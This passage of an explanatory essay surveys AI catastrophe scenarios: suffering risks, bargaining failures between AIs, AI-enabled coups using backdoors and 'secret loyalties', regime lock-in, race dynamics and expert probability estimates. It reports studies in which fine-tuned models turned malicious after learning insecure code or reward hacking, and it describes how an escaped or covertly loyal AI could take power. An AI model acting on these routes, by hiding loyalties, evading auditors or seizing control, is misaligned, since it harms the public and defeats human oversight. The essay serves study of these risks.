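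Tomasik points out that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still need scientists, engineers and experiments, so it could cause suffering on a vast scale. An AI whose goal was to maximise happiness could do so too. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that each second's delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out colonising robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

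Vast suffering could also arise without an AI takeover. Bostrom imagines an economy of digital workers copied from human brains, and notes that anxious or unhappy workers might be the most productive. Companies that kept their workers happy would then lose to companies that did not. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be busy but generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that it would be a lucky coincidence if the most profitable workers were also happy, and Hanson gives no reason to count on it in every case.

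Digital labour could create an s-risk only if useful software can suffer, software that doesn't suffer costs more or works less well, and whoever is in charge is unwilling to accept the extra cost or worse performance. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that such an s-risk is unlikely by default if painless minds are very easy to design.

Human control of a superintelligence would help prevent mass suffering only if the people in control cared about the victims. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that an AI aligned with today's values could lock in the flaws in those values. Most people tolerate factory farming, and they might care even less about digital victims, which might look and sound much less like us than pigs do.

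Humans or AI could also cause suffering without digital minds, by spreading wild animals to other planets, where many would starve or be eaten. Tomasik doubts this would matter as much, because making a planet habitable would take thousands of years and digital intelligence should arrive long before that.

### Threats and conflict

An AI that doesn't care about suffering could exploit one that does. It could threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless its rival hands over territory or resources. Nobody has to suffer if the rival gives in, but if it refuses, the first AI might carry out the threat, perhaps so that others will believe it next time.

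This requires at least two powerful agents that cannot simply overpower each other, and a breakdown in bargaining between them. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains how bargaining could break down even between very intelligent agents. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can bind its successor to demand 60% of it, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Each commits, hoping that the other will see this and settle for 40%. Both then discover that their demands add up to 120% of the resource, and neither can back down. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* likewise argues that intelligence may not be enough to prevent catastrophic conflict, but acknowledges that some very smart people disagree.

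DiGiovanni studies remedies called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. An AI could also give its successor a "surrogate goal", something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal, such as the survival of a worthless statue. An enemy would then threaten to destroy the statue instead of threatening to torture people. The successor would bargain exactly as before, but if talks failed, the enemy would destroy the statue and leave the people unharmed.

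DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such methods without prompting, but early AIs or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed every human, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk began testing whether current models will make commitments that would close off these options, but its *Summer Update 2026* reports that a staff shortage is holding the work back.

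Extortion also complicates the obvious solution of building an AI whose main goal is to reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that rivals would have a reason to create suffering because that AI would give up so much to stop it.

### Deliberate cruelty

Some people enjoy hurting others. Sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that sadists may be unusually good at gaining power. A much more common motive is the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine a regime that keeps its prisoners alive indefinitely to keep punishing them. They also imagine players filling video games with conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. If an AI gave every person a galaxy to rule, with no laws about what happened inside it, some would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

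For this to become an s-risk, a cruel person would need lasting power and an enormous number of victims. Even without digital minds, a dictator could torture everyone alive, but eight billion victims would take a very long time to suffer more than all the humans and animals before them.

AI might also become cruel itself. In an experiment summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Up to half of some models' answers were misaligned. In another study on the same page, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to cheat at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. One of them, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their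 husbands.

These experiments are good evidence that training can produce malicious behaviour nobody asked for, but weak evidence that a superintelligence would want to create suffering, because a chatbot that says vicious things in a test may have no lasting aim. Researchers can partly fix the problem by explicitly telling the model to behave badly during training and removing that instruction afterwards, which makes it less likely to behave badly in general.

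The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) says it has also studied whether AI becomes spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It had not published the results at the time of its annual review. If such training does make AI spiteful, that would matter a great deal, because competitive games are a common way to train AI.

### Near misses

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to torture anyone as an end in itself. But developers are trying to make AI care about people, and an AI whose goals are almost right would be closely concerned with minds like ours while getting something important wrong.

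On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a stray minus sign makes it minimise them. It then fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever humans regard as most evil. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness and fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression or other mental illnesses. Their suffering would be much less intense than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't aiming for it.

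Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes that it is unrealistic, but something like it has happened on a small scale. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could. The engineers could correct the mistake. A near miss becomes an s-risk only if the AI is already too powerful for anyone to correct.

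Even without a bug, an AI might get values slightly wrong by learning people's mistakes along with their values. Sotala and Gloor recall that some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values in Victorian London might have concluded that preserving propriety mattered more than relieving pain.

The near-miss argument implies that progress in alignment research could increase the risk of mass suffering for a while. AI might end up with goals too alien for a near miss if no such research were done, and perfect research would prevent any miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

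This is a poor reason to give up on alignment, because Tomasik's curve covers only near misses. He isn't sure that an almost-aligned AI would cause more suffering overall than an indifferent one. The almost-aligned AI might at least know that torture is wrong, while an indifferent AI would run agonising simulations whenever they were useful. As a precaution, Yudkowsky proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. If an error reversed its goals, the AI would then lack the information to identify and pursue the outcomes people fear most. It would presumably also be worse at building a utopia.

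### How likely is an s-risk?

There is little published work estimating the probability of an s-risk, and none of the works discussed here calculates it. Tomasik gives a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is sometimes the closest figure available, but even a modest increase in suffering would count, and he leaves happiness out of the comparison.

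Sotala and Gloor say that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, without giving a number for either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its guide, considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Both could be right if milder s-risks are fairly likely and the worst are rare, but neither view is based on a calculation. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, if extreme happiness counts as much as extreme suffering. They reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them, because nobody has enough evidence to be so confident. The centre concedes in its recent research agenda that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely".

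Critics can fairly say that each path needs several speculative things to go wrong together. Althaus and Gloor reply that there are many paths and only one has to lead to disaster. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

Their reply is correct but has a limit, because nearly all the paths require both digital minds that can suffer and a civilisation that expands enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these shared conditions has a 50% chance, and that each of the four mechanisms then needs two further things to go wrong, also at 50% each. Any one mechanism then has about a 6% chance of causing an s-risk. If the further conditions are independent, the chance that at least one mechanism does so is about 17%. Adding more mechanisms can't raise the total above 25%, the chance that both shared conditions hold. If every condition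 has a 10% chance instead, the total for the four mechanisms falls to about 0.04%. Both sets of inputs are guesses, and the results differ by a factor of more than 400.

### Who would want this?

Hardly anyone wants vast suffering, and many people want to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by the writer B. West that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people farm animals cruelly because it is cheap, and will stop once growing meat from cells is cheaper, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves.

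This objection is strong against scenarios of deliberate cruelty but much weaker against those where suffering is a by-product. Laziness has been enough to sustain factory farming for decades. West admits that the pursuit of efficiency could still produce enormous suffering.

Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor also cite, offers a different reason for hope. Future civilisations might devote some of their resources to creating as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy. If slightly more civilisations preferred pleasure, total happiness would exceed total suffering. Someone who thinks happiness can offset suffering would then consider the future good on balance, but this would not prevent an s-risk, because the pain would still exist.

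### Can anyone do anything about it?

The centre's guide argues that people can reduce s-risks by finding events in the next few decades that could lock in a bad outcome, such as the emergence of the first AI able to defend its goals against everyone, and making those events less likely. This doesn't require predicting how today's actions will affect suffering in other galaxies, which looks hopeless. But the guide says it may still be very hard to tell which outcomes are more prone to s-risks.

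Althaus and Gloor add that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than reaching the best, which requires getting nearly everything right. For example, developers could give an AI a simple, harmless fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Few people are working on such ideas. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise only $400,000 to meet its budget for 2026. The Center's small size suggests that inexpensive ways to reduce the risk may remain, but also that few outsiders have tested its arguments.

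A ban on superintelligence would block many of the routes described here, but it might not stop people from creating digital minds, which could suffer without being superintelligent. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned slightly in favour of a separate moratorium on digital minds until 2040. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that digital minds would arrive later, when more was at stake.

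A ban would also have a drawback by the standards of people who care most about suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with the right values and no rivals could prevent suffering that might otherwise arise, for instance from ruthless economic competition or from people who use new technology for cruelty. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prevent superintelligence without extreme measures. He would rather let its supporters go ahead in return for a promise to take suffering seriously.

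## How could superintelligence give lasting power to a few people?

Totalitarian regimes, which force a whole population to obey the state completely, have so far been short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four, but murdered about a quarter of the population in that time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. No oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than a century or so, according to Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice group 80,000 Hours.

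Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, known too little about their enemies, faced rival states and eventually died. Advanced AI could weaken each of these limits.

### What has limited dictators

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and serve in the army. Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, discussed this dependence in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A ruler has to keep enough soldiers and officials content, because they might otherwise replace him with someone who serves them better. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as commanders have sometimes done when they thought an order unjust. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors, and obeyed one person, that person could rule without anyone else's cooperation.

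Dictators also have trouble finding out who opposes them. People who live in fear hide what they think, and secret police can't read every letter. AI could read every message, watch every camera and perhaps detect lies reliably, allowing the state to identify conspirators before they can meet. Clare points out that new technology could also help the resistance, for instance by making it easier to share information. But a state that controls the networks and the most capable AI would have a large advantage.

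When a dictator dies or steps down, the successor may change course. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Some rulers have tried to avoid this problem by prolonging their lives. Several Chinese emperors drank immortality elixirs that probably contained poisons such as lead, and Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. With advanced AI, a ruler might be able to put an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, and order it to pursue his aims after his death.

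Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that rival states also undermine totalitarian regimes in peacetime. A regime lasts only if its next generation of leaders still believes in it. Isolating those future leaders from the free world makes the regime fall dangerously far behind its rivals, but exposing them to it may destroy their faith. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were technology that solves this succession problem and political movement towards world government. AI could help with succession. It could also let a closed society keep up with its rivals, because AIs that do research would not have to study abroad.

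AI is unusual because it could weaken all the limits on lasting power at about the same time. Removing only one limit would leave the others in place. A ruler with perfect surveillance can still lose a war, and a conqueror can still die without a suitable heir.

### Seizing a country from within

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how a small group could use AI to seize power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). In his interview, Davidson described three routes, which plotters could combine. In a military coup, they take control of the existing armed forces. With what he calls "self-built hard power", they build their own forces. In autocratisation, a leader wins an election and then removes the checks on the office.

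More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century, but very few were in mature democracies. Davidson doubts that these democracies will stay as safe once their armed forces depend on AI. Coup leaders have usually had to win over some soldiers and persuade others to stay out of the way, but someone with a hidden backdoor into the army's AI systems would not have to persuade anyone.

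Building their own military force would suit the leaders of an AI company, who have no army to subvert. New military technology has often let a small force beat a larger one. Davidson's examples include the English longbow at Agincourt and the industrial technology behind the British Empire. His scenario differs in that a group inside a country develops the technology fast enough to overthrow its own government. Drone factories are hard to hide, so the plotters would have to move very quickly or persuade the government that the weapons were being built for it.

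Davidson thinks power over AI could become concentrated in one company, and then in one person within it. Developing a leading model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer costs very little, and competing models are much alike. Industries with these features tend towards monopoly. A government might also merge the leading projects to protect them from spies, or to stop them from racing each other at the expense of safety. The first company to automate AI research would also progress much faster. A lead of a few months could then grow until, for a year or so, nobody else had anything comparable.

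Employees currently provide a check within the company. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-5, and any of them might have noticed and reported an attempt to make it serve a particular group. Once obedient AI systems can do the researchers' work, the company's leader could tell those systems what values to give the next one, without involving any other human.

Someone who controlled a superhuman AI could have it plan a coup. Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop such a system could also run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Diverting 1% of that computing power would be like having a million brilliant people work full-time on how to seize power, which is more help than any plotter has ever had.

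Davidson finds it even more frightening that the person could build AI with "secret loyalties". Such an AI would appear to respect the law and the interests of society while secretly serving that person. AI would by then be designing its own successors, so the first system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to every later one. Ministries, armies and businesses would adopt these systems for good reasons, and ordinary people would ask them for advice. If the AI already ran the country's institutions, the person would not need force to take power.

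Davidson makes a good case that the technology would allow this, but whether anyone would get away with it is less clear. Auditors, governments and other companies will also have capable AI, which they could use to look for hidden loyalties. This check fails if the plotter's AI is far ahead of theirs, or if they depend on it to build or inspect their own. The danger is therefore much greater with one dominant developer than with several at about the same level.

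These plots also require AI that obeys the plotters. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant acknowledges that a successful coup would be encouraging evidence about alignment, because an AI able to take over a country would have done so on request and then handed power to the person who asked. But the same participant warns that an *attempted* coup could make an AI takeover much more likely. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it in the meantime, so a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself.

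### Losing democracy gradually

Autocratisation is slower and can begin with a popular leader. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power with a mandate for socialist reform. Over the next 10 to 20 years, it lost almost all its checks and balances. In Hungary in the 2010s, Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system. Davidson concedes that the most extreme cases have not started in democracies as mature as the United States.

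AI could make this route easier. An elected leader who wants to break the law usually needs civil servants, prosecutors and police to go along with it, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If obedient AI replaces them, this check on the leader could disappear without any change in the law.

Davidson also gives an economic reason to expect democracy to weaken. He argues that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries with educated, free populations did better than their rivals. If AI did nearly all the work, a country would no longer need healthy, educated citizens to compete. Its government could neglect or oppress them without becoming poorer, and strikes would achieve nothing.

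The historical evidence fits this argument but does not prove it. According to the research institute V-Dem, whose figures Clare cites, every country was autocratic before 1849, and 91 countries are democracies today, although the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago. If democracy spread mainly because it made countries richer and stronger, its long rise gives little reason to expect it to last once that advantage is gone. If it spread because people demanded it and came to value it, voters might protect it while they still have the power to do so. Both explanations are probably partly right. The second gives people a reason to write the protections before AI replaces their labour.

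### One state's dominance over the rest

No state has come close to ruling the world. At their peaks, the British Empire ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongol Empire ruled about 30% of its people. Communist governments, which were often hostile to one another, ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s. Clare argues that AI could make one country more powerful than all the others combined by improving its weapons, cyberattacks and military planning at the same time. That country might not have to fight, because a credible threat could make other governments hand over control of critical systems.

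Fear of this outcome is one of the main reasons given for racing to build superintelligence first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, urged the United States to compete fiercely. He argued that a comfortable lead would give it time for safety work and let it set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Donald Trump has also said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in support of racing.

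Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue against this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. The three risks are that a rival wins the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI altogether.

A country that starts a race to superintelligence may lose it, and the technology that would have secured its freedom would then belong to its enemy. That enemy might have moved more slowly if nobody had been racing. If the United States won, its monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the winners to give up some of their advantage for safety, and Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration would want to.

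A race could cause war because AI makes it hard to tell who is stronger. Satellites can count missiles and aircraft but cannot measure how capable an AI is. One country might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks, so that both enter a crisis expecting to win. AI might threaten the nuclear deterrent too, by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that merely fears losing its deterrent may be quick to fire in a crisis.

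A government might also attack before its rival's AI is ready. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this: leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, a strike on data centres might not end a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely flashpoint.

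Humanity could lose control because safety work takes time that competitors in a race don't want to spend. Secrecy would keep the two countries from sharing safety research and would limit public debate. Officials who believe that defeat means subjugation might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI. The least cautious competitor could then determine what happens to everyone. An escaped AI might even offer a weak government its source code and a promise of world domination in return for help. A government that accepted out of ambition would be helping the AI take over.

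The case for racing is much weaker if there is no race yet. In public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people connected with the United States, many of them in the technology industry, have created almost all of the story that China is racing. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since Washington has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and Chinese intentions could change, though an American declaration that the race has begun might itself change them.

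### Could AI make a regime permanent?

A regime that has taken over the world would still have to outlast its founders. Holden Karnofsky once argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that this part of his argument was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no thorough technical report behind it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman then wrote such a report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

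They first argue that an AI could preserve a regime's aims better than a written constitution can. A constitution is short and vague, and later generations reinterpret it. An AI could represent a founder's values in far more detail and apply them to cases the founder never imagined. The essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, whose views on what the US Constitution meant would be final.

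The regime then has to keep the stored aims from changing. Human institutions drift because each generation learns its values imperfectly from the last, but computers can copy data exactly and correct errors as they arise. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in any year. A single copy will probably flip within 1,000 years. But if the regime keeps 21 copies in different places, compares them every year and restores any that disagree with the majority, an error survives only if at least 11 copies of the same bit flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 3.5 in 10^28 per bit per year. Even for a file of a trillion bits stored for a billion years, the chance of any lasting error is only about one in three million.

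The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, so it doesn't cover a war that destroys every site or a software bug that affects all the copies. It also doesn't help if the original description of the founder's aims was wrong, because the system will preserve the mistake just as accurately.

The regime would also need something to enforce its stored aims, so it would give AI systems control of the army, the police and the computer networks. The AIs could check one another against the original aims and replace any that had changed. Unlike human officials, they would not grow old, get bored or be succeeded by a generation with different views.

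Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents could interrupt such an institution. They think it could last for at least millions of years if it had the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. Their conclusion depends on the regime having no serious rival. A dictatorship that controls one country could use the same methods to stop its values from drifting, but a stronger neighbour could still conquer it.

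A regime may also face a harder problem, which is having to choose between stability and learning. AI that thinks freely about new questions might come to reject the founder's values. The regime could forbid such reasoning, but new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as what counts as harm or which beings matter, so the ban might hold back its technology too. A regime with competitors could fall if its technology lagged. A world government could survive stagnation, which is another reason lock-in is much more plausible without rivals.

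The argument also assumes that people have solved alignment well enough to give even a superintelligence exactly the aims they want. If they have, *AGI and Lock-in* makes a strong case that permanent rule is technically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will get the chance to try it.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a hazarded response to a question full of guesswork. He also said how his estimate would change under different assumptions:

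| Assumption | Chance of a world totalitarian government |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Genetic screening presumably matters because a state could use it to breed obedient citizens. Like AI, it would make people less likely to resist, but in Caplan's estimates it matters far less than the number of countries. He puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism 250 times higher if there is a single country than if the number of countries does not fall.

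These figures imply that Caplan thought a single world state unlikely. If the chance of totalitarianism is 25% under such a state and at least 0.1% otherwise, the overall chance can be 5% only if the chance of a world state is no more than about 20%.

Caplan's 25% includes cases where the number of countries falls to one because a totalitarian state conquers all the others. Since the figures do not separate that danger from the danger of a peaceful federation, they don't show that founding a world government would multiply the risk by 250. The 0.1% is also low partly by definition, because a totalitarian government can hardly rule the world while as many independent countries exist as now. Caplan does fear a peaceful federation too, and warned on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be helping to bring about totalitarianism.

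### Clare's estimate and its critics

Clare originally put the chance that a totalitarian regime gains control of the world and keeps it forever at about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied three guesses:

- a 10% chance that someone eventually invents an AI that gives its controller a decisive edge over all rivals
- a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian
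- a 1% chance that this state can use it to entrench its rule permanently

Readers thought the result was much too low. One questioned whether a regime would need a decisive edge from the start, and whether it had to be totalitarian when it acquired the AI. It might begin as a democracy or even a company, as in Davidson's scenarios. That reader also asked what justified the 1%.

Another reader objected that a regime could do terrible and lasting harm without ruling the whole world. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's economic output. If they use AI to secure themselves at home, and attacking them is too costly, they might keep their share of the future. This reader thought there was perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of the universe forever and cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

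The reader also doubted Clare's claim that other countries have a strong incentive to stop a totalitarian superpower. Germany, Italy and Japan cooperated in the Second World War, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea cooperate to some extent now. Someone replied that today's partners share no ideology and would probably drift apart once cooperation no longer benefited them, much as the victors of 1945 did. The reader answered that a shared hatred of Western democracy might be enough to hold them together. But the reader's main point requires only that the members of the alliance survive, so even a loose alliance would be enough.

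80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. The current version gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that somebody tries to use it for that, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The product is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, roughly a hundred times the original estimate. Changing the inputs to 50%, 50% and 20% would raise it to 5%. Clare says he is very uncertain about all three numbers, and that he put the last one low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate would therefore be too low if people took it as a reason not to resist.

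### What the estimates measure

| Estimate | What has to happen | When it begins | How long it lasts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian government rules the world | Within 1,000 years | At least 1,000 years | 5% |
| Clare, original | A totalitarian state gets a decisive edge from AI and entrenches its rule | At any time | Forever | 0.003% |
| Clare, current | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage over its rivals and entrenches its rule | Within about a century | Indefinitely | 0.3% |
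| Clare's critic | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a substantial part of the universe and causes vast suffering | At any time | Indefinitely | Perhaps over 1% |

Caplan's 5% is more than 1,600 times Clare's original figure, partly because the two estimates cover different outcomes. Caplan's includes a regime that lasts 1,000 years and then collapses, which Clare's excludes. Caplan's also includes regimes that come to power and survive without AI.

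Caplan's estimate and the current version of Clare's look much closer when they cover the same period. If Caplan's risk were the same in every century, 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. The agreement is partly luck, because Clare's definition requires a longer-lasting regime and the risk is unlikely to be the same in every century. If superintelligence arrives soon, much of Caplan's thousand-year risk could fall within the next few decades.

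Neither figure covers the outcome that worries Clare's critic, in which a regime permanently rules part of the world. Clare recognises that a dictator could entrench himself in one large country using AI that he bought, copied or stole after others invented it. He suggests that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which such a dictator might never have. On Clare's own assumptions, the chance that some country falls under permanent tyranny should therefore be higher than 0.3%, though nobody has worked out how much higher.

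## How likely is each outcome?

Estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe run from 0% to more than 95%. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to calculate from, and every estimate is a judgement. People call the number "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", but they mean very different things by "doom".

### The latest estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and that he later added that the risk from today's models is low. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in its main text, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which shortens it from ten years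 to about four.

In November, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put "maybe 20%" on the chance that, within a single year, AI misalignment would stop people from going about their normal lives, as quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). People might be dead or enslaved, or they might be living through a major war that AI had set off, so the estimate covers far more than extinction.

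In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Most people who work on existential risk already think it is serious, and one critic complained that the guest list favoured a single school of thought.

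The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 2% by 2100 and 0.08% before 2030. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates were 10% by 2100 and 1% before 2030.

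Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about harms over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing harm on this scale.

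### Earlier surveys and the 2022 tournament

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

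AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 1,580 researchers took part and the median answer had doubled to 10%. The mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Only about one in ten invitees replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

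The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who traded arguments over several months. The experts ended up putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at roughly 3%, and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37% after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

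The institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Part of this gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe, which required either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's economy or population tiny for a million years. When the organisers asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, the worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, which cut the ratio between their estimates from about 170 to 32.

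### Different questions, different answers

The table lists the main figures, newest first. Figures from groups are medians, except the one from Saeri and colleagues, which is a mean.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | By when | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | Misaligned AI prevents normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | None stated | About 20% |
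| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| The same experts | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | 25% |
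| Tegmark | November 2025 | Humans lose control of superintelligence | No date | Companies can launch it without safety standards | Over 90% |
| Ball | November 2025 | AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people | Within ten years | No further regulation | 0.01% |
| Experts asked by Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Misaligned AI does catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2030 | No new safeguards | About 17% |
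| AI authors | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | None | 10% |
| AI authors | 2023 | The same | No date | None | 5% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | About 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | About 0.4% |

Rows from different groups rarely describe the same event, since people can survive a takeover or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents how likely an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome was, and Scher and colleagues report that 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. That wording also covers terrible outcomes that people survive. Respondents had to assume that somebody had built AI able to outperform humans at every task, so their answers leave out the chance that nobody ever does.

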